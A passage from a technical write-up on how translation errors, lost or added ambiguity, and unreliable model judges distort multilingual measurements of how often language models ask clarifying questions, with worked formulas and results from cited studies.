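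One of Becher's examples is "Theorists have tried two schemes", which a translator rendered as *Bisher ist mit zwei Hypothesen gearbeitet worden* ("So far, two hypotheses have been worked with"). The German adds "so far", which looks like explicitation, but leaves out the theorists. Becher points out that *Theoretiker* has negative connotations in German and would sound odd here, so the translator had a German-specific reason to restructure the sentence.

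Becher's explanation is better supported for the texts he studied, because he looked for a specific cause of each change before appealing to a general one. But he also found that additions in one direction often outnumber the matching omissions in the other. Under either explanation, translation will probably make some requests clearer. If Becher is right, how many will depend on the pair of languages and the kind of text, so the share of ambiguities that survive translation in Italian would be a poor guide to the share in Persian.

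None of these studies counted ambiguities, and a company report is very different from a one-line request. But they suggest a problem with hiring professionals to translate a test of ambiguity. Séguinot describes part of translators' work as editing, and a translator who clarifies an unclear request is doing the job well by ordinary standards. The instructions for such a test therefore have to say that the unclear part should stay unclear.

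### Asking before translating

A translator who can't tell which reading the writer meant can also ask. Pilault, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive-Chain-Prompting*, had a language model do this. The French translation of one of their examples, "Are you sure that it is pretty?", depends on whether "you" is formal or informal, whether that person is male or female, and whether "it" is grammatically masculine or feminine. Even if "you" is one person, this gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible translations.

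The AmbigMT dataset tests how well models handle ambiguity when translating English into French, German, Spanish or Japanese. It covers five problems: the reference of "it", formal and informal "you", words with several senses, gender-neutral names, and gender-neutral professions. Most sets have 1,000 examples from film subtitles, each with some surrounding text that should resolve the ambiguity.

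In their method, the translating model first writes a question about the ambiguity, such as what "it" refers to. A second model, which plays the user and can see the surrounding text, answers in English. The first model then translates with the help of the answer. Both were versions of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. The table shows how often the translation had the right gender for "it" and the right level of formality for "you":

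| Method | "It", Spanish | "It", French | "You", Spanish | "You", French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then translate | 77% | 73% | 67% | 72% |
| Translate with the surrounding text | 68% | 68% | 64% | 65% |
| Translate the sentence alone | 63% | 66% | 62% | 63% |
| Google Translate | 54% | 61% | 50% | 58% |

Asking the user worked better than giving the translating model the surrounding text, even though the user's answers came from that text. The question probably helped by drawing attention to the one detail that mattered, much as the rules did in the Last Translation Benchmark. Asking also helped with problems that the prompt's worked examples didn't cover. For Spanish sentences with gender-neutral names, translations had the right gender 76% of the time with asking and 66% with the surrounding text.

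Neither questions nor surrounding text helped the smallest version of PaLM translate "it" or "you". Pilault and colleagues also examined 50 conversations in which asking a question had not improved the translation. For "it" and "you", most of the errors came from wrong answers by the simulated user, so a real user might get better results. The model asked about every sentence in a dataset where all of them needed a question, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could tell when a question was unnecessary.

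Asking the user what they mean before translating works well when they are ordering a meal or writing to a landlord. It doesn't suit translating a benchmark, because the answer removes the ambiguity that the item is supposed to test. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle mention an older approach that would suit a benchmark better. Emele and Dorna proposed in 1998 that a translation system should keep an ambiguity wherever the target language allows it, and ask the user only where it doesn't. A benchmark builder could replace the items that would require a question.

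### The effect on an asking rate

As in the earlier German example, lost ambiguities lower a model's measured asking rate even if it behaves the same way in both languages. If it asks on 40% of ambiguous requests and 5% of clear ones, and 60% of the translated items remain ambiguous, the measured rate on the "ambiguous" half of the test is

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

Clear items can change too. Let *h* be the model's true rate on ambiguous requests and *f* its true rate on clear ones. Let *s* be the share of ambiguous items that stay ambiguous, and *a* the share of clear items that become ambiguous. Then

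measured hit rate = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*

measured false-alarm rate = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (*s* − *a*)(*h* − *f*)

Lost and added ambiguities therefore both shrink the gap between the two rates, and with it the model's apparent ability to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones:

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gap | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
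| English | 40% | 5% | 35 points | 1.39 |
| 60% of ambiguous items survive | 26% | 5% | 21 points | 1.00 |
| The same, and 10% of clear items become ambiguous | 26% | 8.5% | 17.5 points | 0.73 |
| Mehrparvar and Pezzelle's Persian figures | 22% | 14% | 8 points | 0.30 |

The last row is closer to a worst case than a forecast because their sample was so unusual. But it shows that translation alone could make a model with fairly good sensitivity look almost unable to recognise ambiguity.

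A tester who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards to the true hit rate:

*h* = [measured hit rate − (1 − *s*)*f*] ÷ *s*

With a measured rate of 26%, an *f* of 5% and an *s* of 60%, this gives 40% again. The estimate is sensitive to errors in *s*, however. If the tester puts *s* at 50%, the estimate rises to 47%, and at 70% it falls to 35%.

The correction also assumes that the model asks equally often about the items that survive and the items that don't. This may be wrong, since missing details survive translation more often than double meanings do and may be easier for a model to detect. Suppose that in English it asks about 50% of the items that will survive and 25% of those that won't, which still averages 40%. If it behaves the same way in the target language, the measured rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%, and the formula turns this into 50%, so the model appears to ask more often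 in the target language than in English.

Comparing the two languages only on items that are ambiguous in both avoids this problem. On those items, the model produces clarifying questions 50% of the time in each language. Native speakers of the target language have to decide which items are ambiguous in both.

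## How translation errors affect multilingual test scores

A translation can preserve an ambiguity and still spoil a test item by getting a number, a unit or a name wrong. Most research on such errors measures their effect on accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. These results apply only partly to clarifying questions, because an error that usually lowers accuracy can make a model ask for clarification either more or less often.

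### Translation errors, source faults and translationese

A translation error is a fault that the translation introduces. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give an example from a machine-translated test. A medical exam question describes a 14-year-old boy who is embarrassed because he has grown breasts. The French version later refers to *cette patiente*, a female patient, in whom breast development would mean something quite different.

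A source fault is an error in the original text. One English science question in their collection has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version translates this literally as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. Someone who read only the German would probably blame the translator. Translation can also repair a source fault, as when the odd English phrase "rate of speed" in another question became *hastighed* ("speed") in Danish.

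Translationese is wording that marks a text as translated even though its meaning is correct. A maths problem translated into Spanish might begin *María tiene un perro. Ella lo pasea dos veces al día* ("María has a dog. She walks it twice a day"). This is correct, but a Spanish writer would normally leave out *ella* ("she").

### Marking errors and scoring translations

The most thorough way to check a translation is to have people mark its errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text, or span, and record the error's type and severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) proposes a simpler scheme, in which annotators mark spans and their severity but not the type of error, and then score the whole translation. This scheme was 32% faster than MQM, and annotators agreed with each other more often.

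However, even experts disagree about translation errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of about 0.58 between pairs of MQM annotators for English–German translations and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Automatic quality estimation is cheaper. A program scores a translation by comparing it with the source, without needing a human reference translation. COMET is the best known of the related programs that do use a reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested it on 6,902 examples. Swapping in the wrong source sentence lowered the average score only from 0.88 to 0.84, while swapping in the wrong reference lowered it about ten times as much. A new translation could therefore score well even if it loses an ambiguity, as long as the reference has lost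 it in the same way. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that empty text, text in the wrong language and translationese can also produce unexpected scores.

A translation can also lose an ambiguity and still score high on a metric that uses no reference translation. The question "What should my friend wear to a wedding?" leaves the friend's gender open, and the best answer may depend on it. *¿Qué debería ponerse mi amigo para una boda?* is fluent Spanish with no obvious error, but *amigo* normally means a male friend. A neutral phrase such as *una persona amiga* would leave the gender open, though it sounds stiffer.

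In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 quality-estimation systems on English sentences that leave a person's gender open. They compared professional German, Italian and Spanish translations that specified the gender with ones that didn't. Most systems gave significantly higher scores to the translations that specified it. Neutral translations sometimes need more rewording, which may explain part of the difference. *FairQE* (2026) found a similar bias in the existing systems it tested and reduced it with its own method.

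A benchmark builder who kept only the highest-scoring translations would therefore tend to discard those that preserve this kind of ambiguity.

### The cost in accuracy

Thellmann and colleagues studied EU20, a collection of five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 official EU languages. To find the errors at scale, they used four language models as annotators, along with xCOMET-XXL, a quality-estimation program that also marks spans. They first compared these annotators with professionals, who had marked 225 translated items, 25 in each of nine languages:

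| Automatic annotator | Agreement with people on error spans (F1) | Agreement on whether an item has any error (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The last column can give false reassurance, because if 90% of the items contained an error, a program that marked every item as faulty would score about 0.95. The five automatic annotators hardly agreed about which items had errors (0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only one professional worked on each language, so agreement between people is also unknown.

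For the main analysis, Thellmann and colleagues used 651 item–language pairs, each consisting of one item in one target language. The items came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths problems). Eight open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 32B, answered the items in English and in translation, which gave 4,993 translated answers. (The counts imply that only seven models have results for the maths problems.) Thellmann and colleagues then fitted this regression:

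Pr(correct) = σ(*β*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *β*<sub>S</sub>*S* + *β*<sub>EN</sub>*y*<sub>EN</sub> + *C*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pr(correct) | The probability that a model answers the translated item correctly |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability |
| *T* | 1 if the annotator marked at least one translation error, otherwise 0 |
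| *S* | 1 if GPT-5.2 marked at least one fault in the English source, otherwise 0 |
| *y*<sub>EN</sub> | 1 if the same model answered the English original correctly, otherwise 0 |
| *C* | Adjustments for the target language, the test and the model |
| *β*<sub>T</sub>, *β*<sub>S</sub>, *β*<sub>EN</sub> | The estimated weights of *T*, *S* and *y*<sub>EN</sub> |

Including *y*<sub>EN</sub> helps separate the effect of a bad translation from that of a hard question. Without the adjustment for language, translation faults could look more harmful than they are, because translation systems and the tested models may be weak in the same languages. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally score higher on tests in the languages they translate into well, though this finding concerns the models' own translations,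 not faults in the test items.

With GPT-5.2's annotations, *β*<sub>T</sub> is −0.41, so a translation error multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.66. A 70% chance of a correct answer would drop to 61%, and a 95% chance to 93%. The average drop over all the answers is 6.8 percentage points.

Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with a translation error, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among items the tested model had solved in English, accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower. With xCOMET-XXL's annotations, the difference was 4.6 points across all items, which was only borderline significant, and 6.2 points among those solved in English. Faults in the source text were associated with a drop of about 3.5 to 4 points in the full statistical model, but the data were too sparse to rule out zero effect.

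GPT-5.2 found errors behind 63% of the translated answers, which implies an overall loss of about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points. By the published counts, the models were 73% accurate in English and 59% accurate in translation. Even if the errors caused the whole 4.3-point loss, they would explain less than a third of the 14-point gap. The rest may exist because the models are worse in the other languages or because the annotators missed errors. The regression also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a misplaced comma or a wrong unit.

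The design can't show that the errors caused the drop. Long or technical items may contain more translation errors and also be harder to answer in a second language, even for a model that can solve them in English. Random annotator mistakes, though, would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Thellmann and colleagues also used the annotations to predict how each model would have scored if no translation contained an error. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4.6 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. This is weak evidence that errors affect all models equally, because the regression uses a single coefficient, *β*<sub>T</sub>, for all eight models, so removing the errors in the formula could hardly have changed their order. A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee that a model's score in each language is right, which a tester needs to compare one model across languages.

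### Correcting the questions

A more direct test is to correct the questions and ask them again. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* did this with MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated from English. In English, one problem is to find how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, but the German version leaves out the "not".

After the corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap between English and Japanese fell from 8 points to 0.4, as its accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.6% on the English problems and from 90.8% to 99.2% on the Japanese ones. GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, but more than half of that improvement came from reading French number formats correctly when scoring the answers.

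These results are stronger evidence of causation, because the models stayed the same while the questions changed. But the researchers chose which questions to retranslate by looking for ones that most strong models got wrong. If the models still failed, the researchers retranslated the question again or reworded the English. This would push scores towards 100% even if some failures had nothing to do with translation. The method also missed an error that changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday", because most models worked out the intended day. The researchers found that error only by reading the question.

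The same procedure would not suit a test of clarifying questions, because most of the changes to MGSM made questions clearer or more precise.

### Correct translations that change the task

Even an error-free translation can change a test. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) drew attention to this with XNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Professionals had translated the two sentences of each English pair separately.

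If the pair is "The old man bought a car" and "The old man has a car," one translator might write *El anciano compró un coche* for the first sentence and another *El viejo tiene un auto* for the second. Both are good translations, but they no longer use the same words for "old man" and "car." Models of the time relied heavily on shared words when predicting that one sentence implied another. XLM-R, a multilingual model from Facebook, predicted this for 32% of the English pairs but only 27% of the translated ones, although the correct share was 33% in both.

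Artetxe and colleagues then trained XLM-R on machine-translated text so that the model relied less on shared words. Training on a Finnish translation reduced the average gap between English and the other 14 languages from about 10 points to 7. To check whether translation was responsible, they had native speakers write 2,490 similar pairs in Spanish. Training on translated text raised accuracy by about a point on English translations of these pairs but made no clear difference on the Spanish originals.

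A 2020 study concluded that earlier work had overestimated how much ability models lose when they move from English to another language. Translation affected scores less on question-answering tests whose translators had seen the question and passage together. Current chat models may rely less on words shared between texts, so the 2020 results are a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

### Comparing translated tests with native ones

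Even a perfect translation of an American exam might not measure what matters to people in Sweden. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) compared DeepL translations of MMLU with tests that people wrote in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models and seven pairs of tests.

They first used Kendall's *τ* to check whether the two tests in each pair ranked the models alike. Ignoring ties, *τ* is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A *τ* of 0.89 means that about 94% of model pairs are in the same order, and 0.51 means about 75%.

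High agreement may only show that strong models do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore fitted two regressions for each pair of tests:

- native score ~ *s* + *b*
- native score ~ *s* + *b* + *x*

Here *s* is the logarithm of the model's parameter count, *b* is its score on a reading test in the same language, and *x* is its score on the translated MMLU. The increase in *R*² between the two regressions is the extra share of the variation in native scores that the translated test explains.

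| Native test | Content | *τ* | Increase in *R*² | Evidence that the translated test adds information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | A broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
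| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 0.51 | 0.035 | None |

"Robust" means the result was significant and remained significant when the researchers left out any one of 17 model families. A small increase can be robust if the first regression already predicts the scores well, as it did for Exam-ET, explaining 95% of the variation.

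Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is a better substitute for a native one when the two overlap in content. The Norwegian quizzes don't fully fit this pattern, since they contain a lot of local material. SwedishFacts is also the only native test without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain its poor match. DeepL produced all the translations, so the study can't show how much a better translation would help.

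### Why errors can raise or lower an asking rate

These accuracy studies don't measure clarifying questions. A multiple-choice test doesn't let a model ask one, and on a maths test it would count as a wrong answer. A model that sensibly asked about a faulty item would therefore get no credit.

A translation error can give a model a good reason to ask a clarifying question. In the Danish EU20 version of one legal problem, a piece of land measures 200 acres at first and 200 hectares later, which is about two and a half times as large. If a user sent this, the model should ask which figure is right. That question would count as a false alarm if the item was labelled clear in English, but it might count as a hit if the item was labelled ambiguous, even though it had nothing to do with the original ambiguity. Inconsistent wording can have the same effect without any error. If a conversation mentions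 a *coche* and the request that follows mentions an *auto*, a model might reasonably ask whether they are the same car.

An over-explicit translation removes ambiguity, so models ask fewer clarifying questions, as they do when ambiguity is lost in any other way. "Is 20 pounds a lot for a suitcase?" could be about price or weight, and so could a Spanish version with *libras*. A translator who writes *libras esterlinas* ("pounds sterling") limits the question to price.

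Translators can also lower the rate of clarifying questions by correcting errors in the source text. A model might ask an English speaker whether "terrestrial plants" should be "terrestrial planets", but it won't need to ask in a language where the translator has corrected the word.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose a model behaves identically in two languages, asking about 40% of ambiguous requests, 5% of clear ones and 70% of garbled ones. Translation makes 20% of the ambiguous items over-explicit, so that they become clear, and garbles 20% of the items in each group:

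| | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on "ambiguous" items | 40% | 0.6 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 39% |
| Rate on "clear" items | 5% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The model asks clarifying questions about ambiguous items at almost the same rate in both languages, which looks like consistent behaviour, even though translation has spoiled 40% of those items. The results on clear items show that something is wrong, but a tester who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude both that the model recognises ambiguity less well in the second language and that it asks more readily there.

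The 70% is invented, and the real figure could be much lower, since most models solved the "Thursday" problem despite the error. If the model asked about only 10% of garbled requests, it would ask about 27% of the translated "ambiguous" items instead of 39%. If translation garbled 20% of the items but made none over-explicit, and the model asked about 70% of the garbled ones, the rate would be 46%. A tester can't predict even the direction of the bias without knowing how often each kind of fault occurs and how the model responds to it.

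## Scoring clarifying questions in different languages

To calculate an asking rate, a person or program must decide whether each reply contains a clarifying question. The scorer may be a different person in each language, or a program that works best in English. If the scorer misses more questions in Igbo than in French, the model will seem to ask less often in Igbo.

### From a reply to a label

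A question mark is a poor guide. Here are five possible replies to "Book me a flight to Paris on Friday", which doesn't give a departure city:

| Reply | Question mark? | Clarifying question? |
|---|---|---|
| German: *Sagen Sie mir bitte noch, von wo Sie abfliegen möchten.* ("Please tell me where you'd like to fly from.") | No | Yes |
| Japanese: *Shuppatsuchi o oshiete kudasai.* ("Please tell me the place of departure.") | No | Yes |
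| Spanish: *Desde Madrid hay un vuelo a las 9:40. ¿O sales de otra ciudad?* ("There's a 9:40 flight from Madrid. Or are you leaving from another city?") | Yes | Yes, after an answer |
| Spanish: *¿Quieres que busque también un hotel?* ("Would you like me to look for a hotel too?") | Yes | No, it is an offer |
| German: *Wer träumt nicht von einem Wochenende in Paris?* ("Who doesn't dream of a weekend in Paris?") | Yes | No, it is rhetorical |

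A program that searched for question marks would classify only the third reply correctly. The first two are grammatically requests, but the user's response would supply the missing departure city. The hotel offer also invites a response, but a yes or no wouldn't include that city.

To apply this test, a coder needs to see the request and its possible readings as well as the reply. "Would you like me to look for a hotel too?" would be a clarifying question if the user had written "Sort out my trip to Paris", because it's unclear whether that includes a hotel.

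A reply such as "I've assumed you're leaving from Madrid. Let me know if that's wrong" is borderline because it states an assumption but also invites a correction, much like the third reply in the table. Coders could reasonably count it either way, as long as they do the same in every language. Giving such replies their own code lets a tester calculate the asking rate with and without them.

It also helps to record simple facts about a reply and let a program combine them into labels. Su and Cardie instead had their judge decide separately whether each reply "only answered", meaning that it answered without refusing or asking for clarification. The judge marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to clear questions as answers and none as refusals or requests for clarification. The "only answered" figure should therefore also be 99.5%, but the judge's figure was 93.4%. That six-point gap is about twenty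 times the reported rate at which GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on ambiguous questions (0.3%), and Su and Cardie report no human check that would explain it.

### People, translations and model judges

The most trustworthy coders are people who read the language natively. With two coders per language, a tester can measure how often they agree, usually with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

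Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each coder finds a clarifying question in 5% of replies, they would agree on 90.5% of replies by chance, so 95% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. A high kappa within each language doesn't show that the German coders and the Japanese coders use the same criteria for what counts as a clarifying question. Bilingual coders can check this by labeling some replies in both languages.

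Translating all the replies into English lets one team code everything, but the translation can hide the point of a question. Suppose a user asks in German how to invite someone out on Friday, and the model replies *Duzen Sie sich?* The wording of the invitation depends on the answer, which is whether the two people call each other the informal *du*. A translator might write "Are you on first-name terms?", and a coder who doesn't know German could mistake that for small talk.

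A model judge can label the original text cheaply in many languages, but its accuracy can depend on which model wrote the reply, even within one language. Ellinger and Groh found 98% agreement between a person and their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over English replies from five models. They give no kappa for two of these models, presumably because all 200 replies from the two were of the same type. On the other 300 replies, the judge agreed with the person 96.7% of the time, and on those from Qwen3-32B only 92%.

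### How reliable model judges are across languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on the same questions and reference answers in different languages, drawn from five existing datasets covering 25 languages in total. The judges had to decide whether each answer was correct. Since the content was the same across languages, the verdict should have been the same too.

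They treated each language as a separate rater and reported an average kappa of about 0.3, though the figures in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. When they compared a judge's verdicts in other languages with its verdicts in English, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German on a question-answering task. For Telugu, it was as low as 0.002 on maths problems.

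These figures make the judges look worse than they were. Every answer was correct, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and chance agreement would be very high. On the question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, while Llama 3.3 accepted 79.0% and had a kappa of 0.07. These numbers imply that GPT-3.5's verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time, and Llama's about 69%. GPT-3.5 was therefore far more consistent, even though the two kappas are similarly low. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) likewise found in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that kappa fell towards zero on reference answers even when raw agreement was substantial.

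Because Fu and Liu used only correct answers, they could measure how often a judge rejected a good answer, but not how often it accepted a bad one. A judge of clarifying questions can miss real ones or mistake offers for them, so testing it requires replies that ask clarifying questions and replies that only make offers, in each language.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three judges with human annotators on whether a reply to a request for misinformation complied or refused. Agreement was above 85% in most languages, including English, Arabic, French and Turkish, but lower and more variable in Igbo. Clarifying questions may be harder to label than refusals, which often use stock phrases.

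*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, reports more encouraging results. Three judges and three people scored the same items, and the two groups' average scores correlated at 0.78. The correlation was no weaker in languages with little training data. The paper notes that this is at least as high as the correlation between individual annotators (about 0.71), but averages are less noisy than individual scores. By the standard formula, two panels of three people who agreed as well as these did would correlate at about 0.88, so the judges matched the people well, but not quite as well as another human panel would.

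Few researchers check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges, including Ellinger and Groh's. In 23 of them, the researchers had compared the judge with human judgments or agreed answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. For example, one team built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey recommends checking a sample in every target language.

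### Choosing the judge and its instructions

Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether a judge works better if it translates the text first. Four open models scored machine translations into 11 African languages. The table shows how well their scores correlated with human scores:

| Instructions to the judge | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English, judging the original text | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
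| In English, translating the text into English first | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| In the language of the text | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| In English, with the role of an expert in that language | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

All four judges did worse when they translated first. But part of their task was to judge how natural the wording was, and translation removes most of the evidence for that. A clarifying question would usually lose less in translation. The judges also translated the text themselves, so the result doesn't show how well a separate, stronger translation system would work.

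Writing the instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma's average score across all the tasks by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's by 0.32. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16. Faulty instructions may explain some of these changes, because native speakers had checked them in only some of the languages. Translating the instructions along with the test could therefore create a difference between languages that has nothing to do with the replies.

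Combining judges helps somewhat. Fu and Liu took a majority vote of three open models and got a kappa of 0.32 on the question-answering task. The least consistent of the three scored 0.07 alone, but the best, Qwen2.5, scored 0.36, so voting is mainly useful when the best judge isn't known.

### How scoring errors create a false gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of real clarifying questions that it labels as such, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. (Sensitivity here has its medical meaning, as with a test for a disease, and is not the tested model's *d′*.) If the true asking rate is *p*, then

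observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model asks clarifying questions about 26.5% of ambiguous requests in both French and Igbo. The judge's specificity is 98% in both languages, but its sensitivity is 95% in French and 70% in Igbo.

- **French:** 0.265 × 0.95 + 0.735 × 0.02 = 26.6%
- **Igbo:** 0.265 × 0.70 + 0.735 × 0.02 = 20.0%

The model behaves identically in French and Igbo, but it appears to ask noticeably less and recognise ambiguity less well in Igbo. If it asks a clarifying question for 5% of clear requests in each language, its true *d′* is 1.02, but the judge's labels give 0.88 in French and 0.77 in Igbo.

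A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Igbo, this is (0.200 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 26.5%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are estimated. If people check 200 replies in Igbo, about 53 will contain a clarifying question. A judge that finds 37 of these has an estimated sensitivity of 70%, but the true figure could easily lie between 57% and 81%. The corrected asking rate could then be from about 23% to 33%, a wider range than the false gap the tester was trying to remove.

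When a model rarely asks clarifying questions, the judge's specificity matters more than its sensitivity. A judge with 98% specificity would report a 2% asking rate for a model that never asks. If the observed rate were 0.3%, as for GPT-4.1 in Su and Cardie's test, correcting it with that specificity would give a negative number. The specificity estimate would then be wrong for those replies, since a judge that mislabelled 2% of them as questions would have reported a rate of about 2% or more.

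The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every set of replies. Suppose the judge often misses clarifying questions phrased as requests, like *Sagen Sie mir bitte…*, and one model uses that phrasing more than another. A single sensitivity for German would then be wrong for both models. Ideally, testers would estimate the error rates separately for each language and model, and for ambiguous and clear prompts. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 100%, the judge is close to guessing, and the formula divides by a number near zero, which makes the result useless.

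For a small test, it may be easier to have people correct the judge's labels. They can read every reply the judge marked as a clarifying question to remove false positives, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many questions the judge missed. Models usually ask few clarifying questions, so the first group is small.

### Replies in the wrong language

A user who writes in Hindi may get "Where are you flying from?" in English. The model has asked the right question, but the user may not be able to read it. Coders should therefore record the language of the reply separately from whether it asks a clarifying question.

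Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, made the same separation for accuracy. They tested models in up to six languages, including English, and recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it was in the intended language:

| Model and test | Language of the instructions | Intended language | Score for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, exam questions | Same as the question | 45.2% | 51.8% |
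| Qwen3-32B, exam questions | English | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, reading questions | Same as the question | 98.3% | 4.2% |

Correctness and use of the intended language need separate scores, because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. With English instructions, Qwen answered correctly more often but used the intended language far less often. BLOOM, an older model, nearly always used the intended language but rarely answered correctly.

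Suppose a model asks a clarifying question for 30 of 100 ambiguous Hindi requests, 18 times in Hindi and 12 times in English. Its asking rate is 30%, and its rate of asking in the user's language is 18%. Both rates are useful, because a tester who counted the 12 English questions as failures to ask would underestimate how often the model detects ambiguity in Hindi requests, when its actual mistake was asking in the wrong language.

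Tamo and colleagues identified the language of each reply automatically. This works less well for Hindi typed in Latin letters and for short clarifying questions such as "Paris?", which could be in any of several languages. Replies in the wrong language can also distort the scoring. If a judge detects 95% of the clarifying questions written in English but only 70% of those written in Hindi, a model that answers Hindi requests in English will appear to ask more often than one that answers in Hindi, even if both ask equally often. The correction should therefore use the judge's error rates for the language of the reply rather than the language of the request.

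### Whether the question would settle the reading

Two models can ask equally often and still differ in how much their questions help. Take the earlier German request about a mouse that isn't moving, which could be a pet or a computer mouse:

| Question | Would the user's answer settle the reading? |
|---|---|
| *Meinen Sie das Tier oder das Gerät?* ("Do you mean the animal or the device?") | Yes |
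| *Können Sie mir mehr dazu sagen?* ("Can you tell me more about it?") | Perhaps, but "It started this morning" would not |
| *Haben Sie die Batterie gewechselt?* ("Have you changed the battery?") | No, it assumes the device |

The last question might still prompt a pet owner to correct the misunderstanding, but a direct answer wouldn't show which reading was intended, so the question shouldn't count towards the asking rate.

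Two coders can score the quality of a clarifying question. The first writes a short, natural answer to the question for each reading of the request. The second sees the request, the question and one of these answers, and says which reading the user meant. The score is the share of readings the second coder identifies correctly. A native speaker should write the answers, because a question that works in English may be unclear after a literal translation.

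Scoring whether questions would resolve the ambiguity can reverse a comparison between languages. A model might ask about 30% of ambiguous requests in German and 25% in Spanish. If 50% of its German questions and 80% of its Spanish questions would resolve the ambiguity, it asks a useful question about 15% of the German requests and 20% of the Spanish ones.

Ellinger and Groh's "direct" label is a related measure. A reply is direct if it names all the things that "it" could plausibly refer to and nothing else. They count any request for clarification as correct, however vague, so the two measures can differ a great deal, as they do for GPT-4o's replies to ambiguous questions:

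| Language | Correct | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 36.6% |
| Chinese | 62.1% | 21.2% |
| Russian | 57.3% | 22.0% |
| French | 50.7% | 34.8% |
| Arabic | 47.1% | 30.4% |

The thirty-point gap between English and French shrinks to two points, and Chinese drops from second place to last. GPT-4o may have been almost as good in French as in English at identifying exactly the right candidates, even though some of the French questions in the test were faulty.

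However, the direct label applies to every kind of reply, so these figures don't isolate the quality of clarifying questions. The label is also too strict for judging them. In a short conversation about a helicopter and an owl, "Which one do you mean?" isn't direct because it names neither, but the user's answer would resolve the ambiguity.

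## Test designs that separate the model from the translation

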